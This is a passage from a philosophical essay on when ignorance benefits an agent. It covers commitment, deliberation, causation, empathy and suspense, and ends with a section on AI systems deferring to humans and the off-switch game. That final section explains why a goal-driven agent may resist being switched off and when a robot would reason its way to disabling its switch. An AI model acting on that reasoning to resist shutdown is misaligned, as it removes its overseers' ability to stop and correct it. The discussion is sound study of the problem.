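In most of these cases the agent could avoid the loss without giving up any information. The table compares what it gets or can expect to get when it is uninformed, when others know that it is informed, when they don't know this, and when it visibly commits before they act. The last row is for an agent that follows evidential decision theory.

| Case | Uninformed | Known to be informed | Secretly informed | Informed but committed |
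|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga in Chicken | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second baker | 16 | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| Builder | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Farmer | 7.07 | 5 | 8.54 | 7.07 |
| Looking into Newcomb's opaque box | $990,000 | $11,000 | – | $990,000 |

Olga commits herself to driving on, the baker to baking 6 loaves, and the builder to doing the job properly. The farmer signs the agreement before the news can affect it. In every row, the agent that knows more and can commit itself does at least as well as the one that knows less. If an agent can prove that it will act exactly as it would have without the information, people who care only about what it will do have no reason to treat it differently.

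Rain is an exception because no promise about which box to take will change what the predictor leaves. A nearly perfect predictor leaves $2 for people who don't look out of the window and $1 for people who do. The predictor is in effect paying people not to look, and a millionaire could do the same. Such cases show that people can gain from ignorance, but they could gain from wearing a green hat in the same way if the predictor rewarded that instead.

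Commitments are often harder to arrange than ignorance. A kidnapped woman may keep her eyes shut because she cannot prove that she would never identify her kidnapper. The builder could perhaps sign a contract with heavy penalties, but if no court would enforce it, he might be better off not knowing which shortcut was safe. In such situations ignorance is an easy and convincing commitment, and a perfectly rational agent could have a reason to choose it.

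An agent with total information can't choose ignorance, and it has to commit itself before its rival decides. If Pete is already determined to drive on, locking her steering will only make Olga crash. She needs a reputation as a driver who never swerves, whatever she foresees. Pete will then swerve, and she will foresee it. But Pete may not have heard of her reputation, or may not care. An omniscient driver who is willing to swerve never crashes, but one committed to driving on will sometimes foresee a crash and have to go through with it.

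## Deliberation, causes and patterns in a fully known world

Many philosophers have thought that a person who already knows what she will do cannot deliberate about what to do. If they are right, an agent that knows its whole future cannot deliberate, though everyone else does so daily. Philosophers have made similar claims about reasoning about causes and noticing large-scale patterns, which may also depend on leaving out some information.

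### Deliberating about a known act

Carl Ginet defended this restriction on deliberation in 1962, and Richard Taylor in 1964. Pendergraft (2014), in *Against deliberation restrictions*, discusses Taylor's example of a governor who announces that, as a result of the deliberations he is about to begin, he is going to reprieve Smith. The announcement sounds absurd, because if he already knows the result he seems to have nothing left to deliberate about. Hunt (1995), in *Dispositional Omniscience*, applies the restriction to an omniscient agent. Assuming that there are truths about the future, the argument is roughly this:

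1. A rational agent that knows whether it will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
2. An omniscient agent knows everything it will ever do.
3. No rational agent deliberates about changing what it knows is already past or present.
4. So a rational, omniscient agent never deliberates.

Having no need to deliberate might not be much of a loss. Descartes thought that someone who always saw clearly what was true and good would never have to deliberate. Pendergraft agrees, arguing that people deliberate about having another cup of coffee only when they aren't sure which choice is better. Someone who already knows the answer to a sum is no worse off for not having to work it out.

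Tomis Kapitan drew the more worrying conclusion that no agent can be omniscient or, as he also puts it, that an omniscient being would be "omni-impotent". In *Acting and the Open Future*, Kapitan (1997) argues that acting intentionally requires acquiring an intention, that nobody can acquire one without a sense that the future is open, and that complete foreknowledge rules out this sense. The argument relies on a principle of least effort, which Kapitan (1994) describes as psychological in *The Incompatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*. According to this principle, nobody intends to do something without first feeling that it will take effort, that the effort might succeed, and that it isn't yet settled whether they will make the effort.

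In *Omniprescient Agency*, Hunt (1992) denies that intentions have to be acquired. Someone takes an umbrella intentionally if he takes it because he thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry, but not if the handle catches in his pocket on the way out. His action depends on his beliefs and desires only in the first case. A being that had always had its beliefs and desires could therefore always have had its intentions too. Kapitan replied that intending settles the mind, which must have been unsettled before. In *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, Hunt (1996) answers that this describes deciding, not intending. A man who decided two hours ago to phone his mother this evening still intends to phone her, though he is no longer settling anything.

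Hunt also denies that foreknowledge makes the future seem closed. Kapitan had asked what could motivate someone who already knew what would happen, since effort would be either unnecessary or hopeless. Hunt compares this to an argument that people reportedly made during the bombing of London in 1940: either a bomb will kill you or it won't, so precautions are either useless or superfluous. The mistake is to assume that what will happen would happen whatever anyone did. If K means that an agent knows p, and □ means "necessarily", then

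□(K → p) and K together imply p, but they do not imply □p

A teacher may know that a student will fail the course and also know that he will fail only because she will give him a failing mark.

She knows this because she has already decided. To separate knowledge from decision, Hunt borrows Alvin Goldman's story about a man who finds a book of predictions about his own life. The predictions keep coming true, so he also believes the last one, that in five years he will do something he has no wish to do now. He doesn't yet intend to do it, and will form the intention only when his circumstances change. Goldman accepted that people can't deliberate about what they already know they will do, but thought they could still decide to do it.

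Kapitan later pointed out that an omniscient God's beliefs about his future acts are already in the past and cannot be changed. If those beliefs cannot be false, the acts seem fixed as well. Hunt considers this a better argument, but it depends on whether divine foreknowledge leaves anyone free, an old dispute in which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no reply has been entirely convincing. The argument also gives the agent no reason to want ignorance, because if past beliefs about an act make it unavoidable, not knowing about them would only let the agent feel free.

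### Probabilities for one's own choices

Isaac Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do. On this view, deliberation rules out even uncertain predictions, so a diner choosing between red and white wine shouldn't think she is 60 per cent likely to have the red. Hájek examines the main arguments for the view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and rejects them all.

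Levi's best-known argument starts from a diner who gives probabilities to her options and is certain that she will choose rationally. She must then give every bad option a probability of zero. If she counts as available only the options she thinks she might take, she excludes the bad ones before applying any principle of rational choice, which leaves nothing for those principles to rule out. Hájek replies that a rational person can doubt that she will be rational. Even if she is certain that she will choose the best wine, she may still have to work out which one it is. She could also order a shot of petrol, if the restaurant sold it, even if she were sure she wouldn't.

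Wolfgang Spohn's argument is based on betting. The odds at which people will bet on something usually show how likely they think it is. But if a diner slightly prefers white wine and someone offers her a bet that pays enough if she orders red, she will take the bet and order red, whatever probability she had given it before. Hájek thinks this shows only that betting odds are a poor measure of probability when the bet affects the outcome. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if someone had promised him a million dollars to do it.

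Some theories treat deliberation as a process of revising these probabilities. In the kind of model that Brian Skyrms developed, an agent raises the probability of any option that looks better than her present average. Suppose red is worth 6 to the diner and white is worth 4, and she starts at 1/2 for each. One simple rule multiplies each option's probability by its value and divides by the average value:

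new p(red) = p(red) × 6 / average value

Her probability of choosing red rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then to about 0.69 and 0.77, and gets closer and closer to 1.

Hájek also imagines someone who knows a great deal about two people's choices and knows that she is one of them, but not which. Her position is much like that of Lewis's two gods. She can presumably estimate what each person will choose, and it would be strange if she had to give up one of these estimates when she found out which person she was.

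Hájek makes a strong case that people can estimate their own choices while they deliberate, but an agent with total information isn't estimating. It already assigns its choice a probability of 1, as the diner does when the calculation ends. Pendergraft offers a closer case, in which someone knows what he will choose. Gavin is the last of many plaintiffs to hear a settlement offer. All the others have accepted it, though they aren't allowed to tell him the terms. He has no reason to think he is different, so he knows that he will accept too. When he hears the terms, he can still weigh them. Pendergraft concludes that settling what one will do is different from settling what to do.

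One might object that Gavin is only finding out why he will accept. Pendergraft answers that this would require Gavin to have chosen before he heard the terms, which seems odd. Gavin can deliberate, but having something to learn helps him do so. An agent with total information would already know the terms and how good they were for it.

If such an agent did want to deliberate, it might only have to stop thinking about what it knew. Hunt observes that a woman who has heard that a concert is cancelled can still deliberate about whether to go if she isn't thinking about the cancellation. Only knowledge that she has in mind would stop her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is hard to see how a being capable of omniscience could be unaware of part of its knowledge. But the agent might only need to keep its forecast from affecting its reasoning. According to Hájek, Huw Price has suggested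 that people who are deliberating may have "muted" probabilities for their own acts, which don't guide the decision. Deliberation therefore seems to require at most setting a forecast aside, and if Pendergraft is right, it doesn't require even that.

### The paradox of predictability

Dana is about to reach a fork in the road, and she likes to prove people wrong. If someone shows her a forecast f, she does the opposite:

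a(left) = right and a(right) = left

A forecast f is correct only if a(f) = f, and neither forecast meets this condition. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that nobody can always predict a free agent's choices, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if her choices aren't random.

The paradox proves that nobody can show Dana a correct forecast if she will always defy it. This doesn't depend on freedom, because an engineer could wire a lamp to turn green when someone typed "red" and red when someone typed "green". The paradox also doesn't rule out knowing what Dana will do. A predictor could show her a card with "left" on it, knowing that this would make her go right, and keep the correct forecast in a sealed envelope.

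Even this depends on the choice being all or nothing, as it is for Dana, who either goes left or doesn't. Herbert Simon pointed out in 1954 that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast even when voters react to it. For example, if a published forecast of f per cent for a candidate leads 60 − 0.2f per cent of people to vote for her, a forecast of 50 per cent will be right.

An agent with total information would know what is in any sealed envelope. No agent can both know all its future acts and be sure to defy every forecast it knows, because its knowledge would then be false, which is impossible. To be as contrary as Dana, it would have to be ignorant of some of its future acts, unless it defied only the forecasts it was thinking about and could put the others out of its mind. It is hard to see what it would gain by this. Dana doesn't act against her own knowledge either, since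 she knows she will ignore the card.

### Causes in a complete description

Bertrand Russell argued in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912) that advanced sciences such as astronomy have no use for causes. Astronomers use equations that relate the positions and motions of the planets at different times. From the state of the solar system today, they can calculate where Mars will be next year and where it was last year. If this made today's state a cause of next year's, today's state would also be a cause of last year's. Russell also thought that a cause complete enough to guarantee its effect would have to include so much of the surroundings that it would probably never recur. An agent with the complete description might therefore know every event and find no causes among them.

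The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines causes by what happens when someone intervenes. Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms. A woman who sees the needle fall should expect a storm, but she can't cause one by pushing the needle down with her finger. In Pearl's notation,

P(storm | needle falls) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle falls)) = P(storm)

The word "do" means that something outside the model sets the needle and cuts its usual connection with the air pressure. Pearl remarked in *Causality* (2000) that if the model contained the entire universe, interventions would disappear, and causation with them, because nothing would be outside the model. The woman's finger, her brain and everything that led her to push would be in it too. He added that scientists rarely have this problem, because they study one piece of the universe at a time.

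In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2007), Price argues that the difference between cause and effect reflects the viewpoint of creatures that deliberate in time. While someone deliberates, she takes the past as fixed and her act as open, and asks what would follow from that act. Hájek quotes Frank Ramsey's earlier statement of this idea: "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". Price would say that creatures who remembered our future and planned for our past could reasonably see causation running the other way.

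Realists about causation reply that which actions work depends on facts about the world. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that we need causal laws to tell good strategies from bad ones. In her example, people who bought life insurance from a certain company for teachers lived longer than average, but nobody could live longer by buying a policy. This is true from any point of view. An intervention doesn't require a person either, since a falling branch that knocked the barometer's needle down wouldn't bring a storm any more than the woman's finger would. Someone with a model of the whole universe could still ask what would have happened if the needle had been lower, even though there was nothing outside the universe to move it.

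The realists seem right about which strategies work, and Price can largely agree, because he thinks causal claims can be correct for creatures like us. It is less clear whether the direction from cause to effect would exist if nobody deliberated. Many realists point to physical differences between past and future, such as that cups smash but don't reassemble themselves. If they are right, total information includes facts about what causes what, whereas if Price is right, it includes facts about what counts as a cause for creatures that plan for the future, just as it includes how a mug looks to Jones from the doorway.

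For the agent itself to reason about causes, it would have to treat some things as open even though it knew they were settled. An engineer who has already decided not to close a valve can still work out what would happen if she closed it. She leaves her decision out of the calculation without forgetting it. Causal thinking therefore requires the ability to set information aside, but it gives the agent no reason to want less information.

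### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who predict human behaviour from physics alone, much as Laplace's demon would. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they don't know that he has beliefs or is buying anything. So they don't see that the effect on the market would have been the same if he had dialled with another finger or if someone else had placed the order. Dennett thought they would be missing a real pattern.

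He also imagined a contest between a Martian and an ordinary person. They listen as a woman learns on the phone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by tracking an enormous number of particles, and can't understand how the person did it with so little information.

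We can say more exactly when a coarse description is enough. Let s be the complete state of the world, F(s) the state that follows it, and g(s) a coarse description of s, such as "he has ordered 500 shares". The coarse description can predict its own future if there is a rule G such that

g(F(s)) = G(g(s))

for every state s. All the details that g leaves out then make no difference to what g will describe next. A list of particles contains those details but doesn't mark them as irrelevant.

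Dennett's later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) uses the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid switches on or off according to its neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider with nothing in its way knows that it will move 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps, whereas working this out by updating every cell of a 200-by-200 grid takes 16 million updates.

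A coarse description can also give a better explanation. In an example by Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. Saying that it pecked because the thing was scarlet wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a crimson one.

An agent with total information would not make the Martians' mistake. Since g(s) depends only on s, anyone who knows the complete state and the rule for g can work out the coarse description. The agent doesn't need to, because it already knows that the man bought 500 shares. The Martians, like Mary in her room, know all the physics, which is less than total information.

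The agent might still have trouble choosing a coarse description, because there are 115,975 ways to sort just ten states into groups and most of them are useless. Under Dennett's test, a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail, perhaps with a few errors. The agent would know how long each description is and how many errors it contains. Which patterns are worth its attention also depends on its goals, but knowing less about the particles wouldn't help it decide.

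An agent can use a coarse description while still knowing the details, as long as it doesn't attend to them. A proofreader, for example, knows how every word on a page is spelled but has to stop looking at the letters to follow the story. An agent that could never stop thinking about individual particles might be as slow as Dennett's Martian. It would need better control of its attention, which it could have without losing any facts.

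## Fear, surprise and discovery, which require not knowing

Some states seem to require that a person lack a piece of information, and ignoring it isn't enough. A woman who has found out about her own surprise party can put it out of her mind while she decides where to have lunch. When her friends leap out from behind the sofa, the noise may make her jump, but she won't be surprised to find them there. An agent with total information would never be in any of these states, and perhaps wouldn't know what they were like either.

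### The argument from fear

In 1978 the philosopher David Blumenfeld argued that no being could be both all-powerful and all-knowing, because such a being could not fully understand fear, frustration or despair. Nagasawa (2003), in *Divine Omniscience and Experience*, sets out the reasoning, which comes to this:

1. An omniscient being fully understands every concept.
2. Nobody fully understands the concepts of fear, frustration and despair without having felt them.
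3. A necessarily omnipotent being could not feel them, because feeling them involves a kind of weakness.
4. So no necessarily omnipotent being is omniscient.

Nagasawa points out that step 2 has to be a necessary truth. If it merely happened to be true, like the fact that people can't breathe under water, an omnipotent God could make it false. A parallel argument replaces power with goodness: a perfectly good being has never wanted to do evil, so it can't know what wanting to do evil is like. Nagasawa's later book, *God and Phenomenal Consciousness*, calls this kind of reasoning the argument from concept possession. Like the story of Mary, the argument assumes that nobody can get the knowledge without having the experience.

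The argument depends more on power than on information. Suppose a prisoner has total information but can't open her cell door. She knows the date of her execution and that every appeal will fail. She can certainly feel frustration and despair. Whether she can feel fear is less clear. Robert Gordon argued in 1980 that people fear that something will happen only while they don't know whether it will. Even if he was right, she can dread the execution, and dread probably feels enough like fear for her to learn a good deal about fear from it.

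A better test is ignorance itself. Lovering (2012), in *Does God know what it's like not to know?*, argues that omniscience requires the greatest possible experiential knowledge as well as the greatest possible propositional knowledge, and that God therefore can't be essentially omniscient. We can put the problem in steps:

1. An omniscient being knows every truth at all times.
2. It also knows what it is like not to know a truth.
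3. Only someone who has at some time not known a truth knows what that is like.
4. So no being is omniscient.

*What God only knows* (Frise, 2013) replies that Lovering gives too little support for the second step and for the claim that nobody could meet both requirements.

The second step is also unclear, because most ignorance doesn't feel like anything. A medieval farmer didn't know that oxygen existed, but he never noticed the gap. People do notice wondering, being puzzled, or having a name on the tip of the tongue. If "what it is like not to know" means these experiences, an agent with total information might have had some of them. Lewis's two gods know every impersonal truth, yet each can wonder which god he is. The argument is therefore a problem only for a being that also knows who, where and when it is.

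### Understanding a state without having been in it

In *On Two Alleged Conflicts Between Divine Attributes*, Alter (2002) suggests three indirect ways God could come to understand fear. God could perceive it in the minds of frightened creatures, imagine it by combining simpler feelings, or have a false memory trace of it, like the one a surgeon might give Mary.

Nagasawa rejects all of these because they conflict with traditional beliefs about God. Suppose someone reflects vividly on her fear during a silent prayer, and God perceives what she feels. God's knowledge would then depend on what human beings happened to go through, though theologians have held that God depends on nothing. Alter had anticipated a related objection, that God would not have understood fear before frightened creatures existed, and answered that God could have created one at the first instant of the universe. Nagasawa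 also doubts that fear has suitable parts from which God could put it together, and he cites Aquinas's view that God doesn't reach knowledge by reasoning. Finally, a memory trace seems to need a brain, which God doesn't have.

Unlike the God of this tradition, an agent with total information could have a brain, depend on other people and work things out step by step. Nagasawa's doubt about whether fear has suitable parts would still apply to it, because philosophers disagree about whether anyone's fear is made up of simpler states. His objection that a false memory trace seems to bring a false belief about the past would also apply. Alter answers that God would know that the apparent memory didn't come from any real fear. Nagasawa replies that someone can believe a thing while knowing that it is false. This is hard to accept. A man who vividly remembers falling into a pond as a child may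 learn from his mother that it was his brother who fell in. He can still picture the fall without believing that it happened to him.

Ignorance is especially easy to remember without returning to it. A girl who has opened a birthday present still knows it was a torch when she remembers shaking the box and wondering what was inside. So if a memory trace is enough to know what a state is like, total information does not rule out knowing what it is like to wonder.

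Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, gives a different reason to doubt that a person must have been in a mental state to know what it is like. David Hume imagined someone who has seen every shade of blue except one, and thought this person could picture the missing shade. Someone who has seen a red cube and a blue sphere can also imagine a blue cube. Keller proposes that people have a weak faculty of "phenomenal intuition" that fills small gaps like these, and that God's would be much stronger.

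How well a being with total information could fill in experiences it lacked would depend on the ones it already had. Keller asks whether God could work out what every colour looks like from black and white alone, or would first need to have seen a shade of each primary colour, and leaves the question open. The same question arises about wondering, because a being that had never been unsure of anything, even of who it was, might have no experience similar enough to start from.

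### Perfect empathy

Zagzebski argues in *Omnisubjectivity* that an omniscient being must have omnisubjectivity, a complete grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective. Such a being must know how Mary's experience changed when she first saw colours after a life in black and white, whether or not she learned a fact. Zagzebski thinks the only way to tell such experiences apart is to have them, at least in imagination.

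Zagzebski models this on ordinary empathy. In an example from Julinna Oxley, a friend of Oxley's has lost her mother after years of quarrels. Oxley, who gets on well with her own mother, tries to feel her friend's mixture of grief, anger and guilt. If she only imagined losing her own mother, she would feel the wrong grief. She has to take on her friend's perspective, for her own reasons, while staying aware that she is copying someone else's feeling. Zagzebski calls this a dual perspective. An omnisubjective being would do the same perfectly for every conscious state of every creature, including bats.

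The being's dual perspective is supposed to keep it from getting confused. Zagzebski holds that "a copy of an emotion is an emotion", so the being really feels surprise when it empathises with Mary's surprise at seeing colours. But a copy of a judgement is not a judgement, so the being can represent Perry's thought that he is making a mess without thinking that it is making one itself.

It is harder to say what a copy of ignorance would be. Suppose Tom is playing hide-and-seek and thinks his sister is under the bed, while the omnisubjective being knows she is in the wardrobe. The being can copy Tom's excitement, his mental picture of the bedroom and his guess, without believing the guess. But Tom's ignorance is a gap in his knowledge rather than a feeling or a guess, and the being has no such gap.

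Zagzebski could say that the being needs to copy only what is in Tom's mind, because that is all there is to how the game seems to him. This seems right but incomplete, because Tom's excitement fills his mind, whereas the being has its copy while also knowing that his sister is in the wardrobe. Zagzebski accepts that an empathetic copy always differs from the original in one way, because the empathiser knows that it is a copy. That difference may not matter much with grief, but with ignorance it may be the very thing the being was trying to grasp.

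An actor playing Romeo has a similar problem. He knows Juliet is only asleep, but he can still weep over her body. Something in him is like Romeo's despair, but his mind as a whole isn't in the state Romeo's would be in, so we might say he knows what Romeo's despair is like without having despaired himself.

Keller distinguishes versions of omnisubjectivity that he thinks people often confuse. If it means knowing every truth that anyone could express with "I", it faces the same difficulties that indexical arguments raise for omniscience. If it means occupying everyone's perspective, God would have to share people's false beliefs and sinful outlooks. If it means only understanding how first-person belief differs from third-person belief, it is trivial, since anyone who has read Perry understands that difference. Keller thinks the interesting version concerns only what experiences are like,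 and that this version is possible but unproved.

Keller is not persuaded by Zagzebski's further arguments either. In a 2023 book she argues that God is present in everything, and so in our subjective states. Keller compares this to inferring that my blood is in pain because I am in pain and my blood is in me. Zagzebski also argues that a being with a first-person grasp of our experiences could love us more fully and judge us more fairly. Keller grants that this is appealing, but points out that it would also be wonderful if God could undo past mistakes, and most theologians deny that God can.

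Keller says that he knows his wife very well without knowing exactly what it is like to be her. He thinks God could understand her far better than he does, also from outside, and that she would have little reason to be disappointed if God couldn't do more than that. Similarly, a judge who wants to know how strongly a thief was tempted may need to know only how hungry the thief was and how hunger affects people. But a hungry person might understandably prefer a judge who had once been hungry.

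According to Keller, Zagzebski allows in her book that God can grasp a sinful feeling such as wrath by imagining it without feeling it. This protects God's goodness, but it is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim that a copied emotion is an emotion. If God can grasp wrath this way, God could presumably also grasp fear and surprise without feeling them.

### Two minds, or one that forgets

Christians traditionally believe that Jesus was fully God and fully human, so they have a special reason to ask how one person could have both total and limited knowledge. In Mark's Gospel he says he doesn't know the day or hour when the world will end, and Luke writes that he grew in wisdom.

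Thomas Morris proposes in *The Logic of God Incarnate* (1986) that Jesus had two minds. His divine mind knew everything, while his human mind learned to talk, got tired and didn't know the date. The divine mind had full access to the human mind, but the human mind had access to the divine one only when the divine mind allowed it. Morris compares this to dreams in which a sleeper runs in terror from a bear while aware, at another level, that he is dreaming. The terrified part of him doesn't have this information, or can't use it.

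Morris also uses the smaller mind's ignorance to explain how Jesus could feel tempted if, being God, he could not sin. A man can be tempted to leave a locked room if he doesn't know that it is locked. Similarly, Jesus could struggle with a temptation if his human mind didn't know that he was bound to resist it. Not knowing makes a real struggle possible, which many Christians value, while the same person still has all the information in his divine mind.

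It is hard to say whether this person knows the date, since he apparently both does and doesn't. Keller discusses attempts to avoid contradictions like this by saying that the person knows it *as God* and doesn't know it *as a human being*, but he is unsure whether such phrases help. They do make sense for the dreamer, since we can say which part of his mind produces the fear and which part is aware of the dream. But the more separate the two parts are, the more they look like two people.

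The alternative is to give knowledge up. Kenotic theories take their name from the Greek word for emptying, after a passage in which St Paul says that Christ "emptied himself". On the strongest version, God the Son really stopped being omniscient when he became human and recovered his knowledge afterwards. This conflicts with the belief that God is omniscient by nature. Defenders such as Ronald Feenstra answer that the property essential to God is being omniscient unless he freely and temporarily chooses not to be. This avoids the contradiction, but the property seems designed for that purpose.

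In Morris's model, the larger mind is in much the same position as an omnisubjective being watching Tom, except that the ignorant mind is also its own. It gains a limited perspective and loses nothing. In the kenotic model, no part of the person keeps the missing knowledge, so the ignorance is complete while it lasts. Afterwards the person can remember being ignorant. But in the meantime he can't use the missing knowledge when he needs it, and he can't decide to take it back if he has forgotten that he ever had it. He would have to arrange for its return beforehand or rely on someone else to restore it. Christians who hold this view can say that the Father and the Holy Spirit remained omniscient.

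Living one life would not teach God what every other life is like. Keller observes that even a perfect grasp of the experiences of a carpenter in Nazareth would reveal little about what it is like to be a bat. If having an experience were the only way to know it, God would have to become every conscious creature.

### The crime novel

Knowing what a state is like is different from being in it, and either can be worth having without the other. A retired footballer may remember exactly what it was like to score in a cup final and still wish he could do it again. A ship's doctor may know just as well what seasickness is like and be glad she doesn't have it.

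Blumenfeld's and Lovering's arguments concern only what an agent can know. But suppose that an agent with total information has a perfect memory trace of reading a crime novel for the first time. It knows what it is like to suspect the wrong character, to change one's mind and to be surprised by the ending. When it picks up a new novel, though, it already knows who committed the crime. If reading a novel in suspense is good, the agent misses that good, and knowing all about suspense doesn't make up for it.

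Good's theorem doesn't rule out avoiding a novel's plot summary, because reading the novel is worth less to a person who has already read the summary. The summary would spoil a pleasant evening rather than lead her to a worse choice, and part of the pleasure comes from how her beliefs change as she reads the novel.

The economists Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica gave an exact model of this pleasure in *Suspense and Surprise* (2015). A reader feels suspense when she expects her beliefs to change a lot in the next moment, and surprise when they have just changed a lot. Suppose that either the gardener or the cook is guilty, and let p be the probability that the reader gives to the gardener after chapter t. If we square the changes in p and then take a square root, we get

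suspense after chapter t = √(2 × expected value of (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²)

surprise in chapter t = √(2 × (pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²)

The 2 is there because her belief about the cook changes by the same amount. The table follows her through a four-chapter novel.

| Chapters read | Probability that the gardener did it | Where the next chapter may take it | Suspense | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.35 | – |
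| 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 or 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.07 or 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0 or 1 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.09 |

After the first chapter, the reader thinks the gardener probably did it. The second chapter has a probability of about 0.85 of making her surer, and otherwise it gives him an alibi. It gives him an alibi, and she is very surprised. The cook turns out to have done it. Her suspense and surprise each total about 1.4.

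A rational reader can't expect her beliefs to move in a particular direction, since if she did she would move them already. The average of the possible next values of p is therefore always its present value. It follows that the squared changes in p, added up over the whole book, have an expected total of

p₀ × (1 − p₀) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

however the novelist arranges the clues. A novelist can only decide how to spread this amount out. This novel spends 0.0625 on each chapter, which gives the greatest total suspense possible in four chapters. Twists therefore become rarer and larger as the book goes on.

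If a friend tells the reader who did it before she starts reading, all her uncertainty is resolved at once. She gets a single surprise of √0.5 ≈ 0.71, then no suspense or surprise for four chapters. An agent that has always known the ending has a p of 0 from the start, so its suspense and surprise are 0 throughout.

The model leaves out other reasons for reading, and it implies that nobody could feel suspense on a second reading, though many people say they do. Richard Gerrig (1989) found some evidence that they are right. In his experiments, people read passages about well-known events, and some passages made the outcome sound doubtful. After reading that George Washington might refuse to become president, people took longer to confirm that he had become president. They hadn't forgotten the fact, but the story seems to have made it harder to use. The philosopher Noël Carroll suggested that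 a reader can feel suspense just by imagining that the outcome is uncertain. If so, an agent with total information might enjoy some suspense by controlling its attention. That seems less likely to work for surprise, since the cook's guilt can surprise only a reader who expected something else.

### Experiments on spoilers

Knowing the ending may not reduce people's enjoyment much. In *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011), Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld gave 819 students short stories by authors such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and John Updike. Of the twelve stories, four had an ironic twist, four were mysteries and four were more literary. Some students first read a paragraph that gave the ending away, and others did not. They then rated the story from 1 to 10, and the researchers excluded ratings from anyone who had read it before.

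The students liked all three kinds of story better with the spoiler. The difference was largest for the mysteries, which scored about 7.3 with a spoiler and 6.6 without one. Even that difference is fairly small. If we picked one student from each group at random, the one who had read the spoiler would give the higher rating about six times in ten. Leavitt and Christenfeld later suggested that a spoiler makes a story easier to follow, so readers can pay more attention to how it is told.

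Other researchers have not confirmed the benefit of spoilers. Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum (2015) had 412 people read short stories with and without spoilers. The readers enjoyed the unspoiled stories more and found them more suspenseful and moving. William Levine, Michelle Betzner and Kevin Autry (2016) followed Leavitt and Christenfeld's method closely and didn't find that spoilers helped. The effect probably depends on the story and on how much the spoiler reveals, and it seems modest whether spoilers help or hurt.

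Even Leavitt and Christenfeld's result would give little reassurance to an agent with total information. Their students knew who did it, but not how the detective would find out, what the characters would say or what the next sentence would be. The agent would know every word before opening the book, like a reader who has memorized it. Such a reader may still love the book, as people love songs they know by heart, but she no longer discovers anything in it.

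### Finding out for oneself

Some people value finding things out more than having the answers. The eighteenth-century writer Gotthold Lessing wrote that if God offered him all truth in one hand and the constant search for truth in the other, he would choose the search, even if it meant always making mistakes. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a utopia in which people could get any answer they wanted from computers. He thought some of them would rather work on the problems themselves, just as people who do crosswords don't look up the solution.

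Lessing's choice seems extreme, since a doctor looking for a cure should presumably take it if someone offers it to her. The search matters to her mostly because of what she hopes to find. But a person doing a crossword wants to solve it herself, which she can do only if she doesn't already know the answers.

An agent with total information that wanted to solve a crossword would therefore have a reason to know less. In most of the cases with rivals and predictors, it could have kept its information and committed itself to ignoring it. That wouldn't help here, because filling in an answer it already knows isn't solving the clue. Perfect empathy might give the agent some of the pleasure. If Zagzebski is right about copied emotions, it could feel the surprise of everyone who ever read a crime novel while still knowing who did it, though it wouldn't have solved anything itself.

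The agent would need to forget very little. A person who could forget the murderer's name in a mystery novel for one evening, and be sure of getting it back, would lose almost nothing and could enjoy the book. Forgetting that her house was on fire would be dangerous. The strength of this reason also depends on whether the agent enjoys being surprised or cares about working things out. An agent that cared only about curing diseases would have no reason to forget the answers to a crossword so that it could solve it.

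## Uncertainty about human preferences as a reason for AI to defer

An agent that cared only about curing diseases might try to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't cure anything while it was off. Almost any fixed goal gives an agent some reason to keep running, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. One proposal is to build AI systems that aim to do what people want but are uncertain what that is. Such a system would have a reason to let people stop it, so people would benefit from its uncertainty.

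### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this proposal using a model with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an act that is worth U to the human. She knows what U is, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot wants to maximise her utility, and it has three options:

- act without asking, which is worth U
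- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the act and wait for her either to allow it or to switch the robot off

Suppose she is rational, so she allows the act if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the robot off. Proposing the act is then worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expected value by the robot's probabilities. The right side is the most the robot can expect without asking, so deferring to a rational human is never worse. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, deferring is strictly better.

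This is another form of Good's theorem about free information. Without asking the human, the robot has to choose the same act whatever the value of U. Asking lets it choose the better act in each case, because the human's decision shows whether U is positive or negative.

The proof assumes that her decision is connected to U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the robot U some of the time and 0 the rest, which can't be better on average than always getting whichever has the higher expected value. A robot that believed her decision was random would therefore have a reason to disable its switch whenever it expected its act to do good.

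### Booking a hotel

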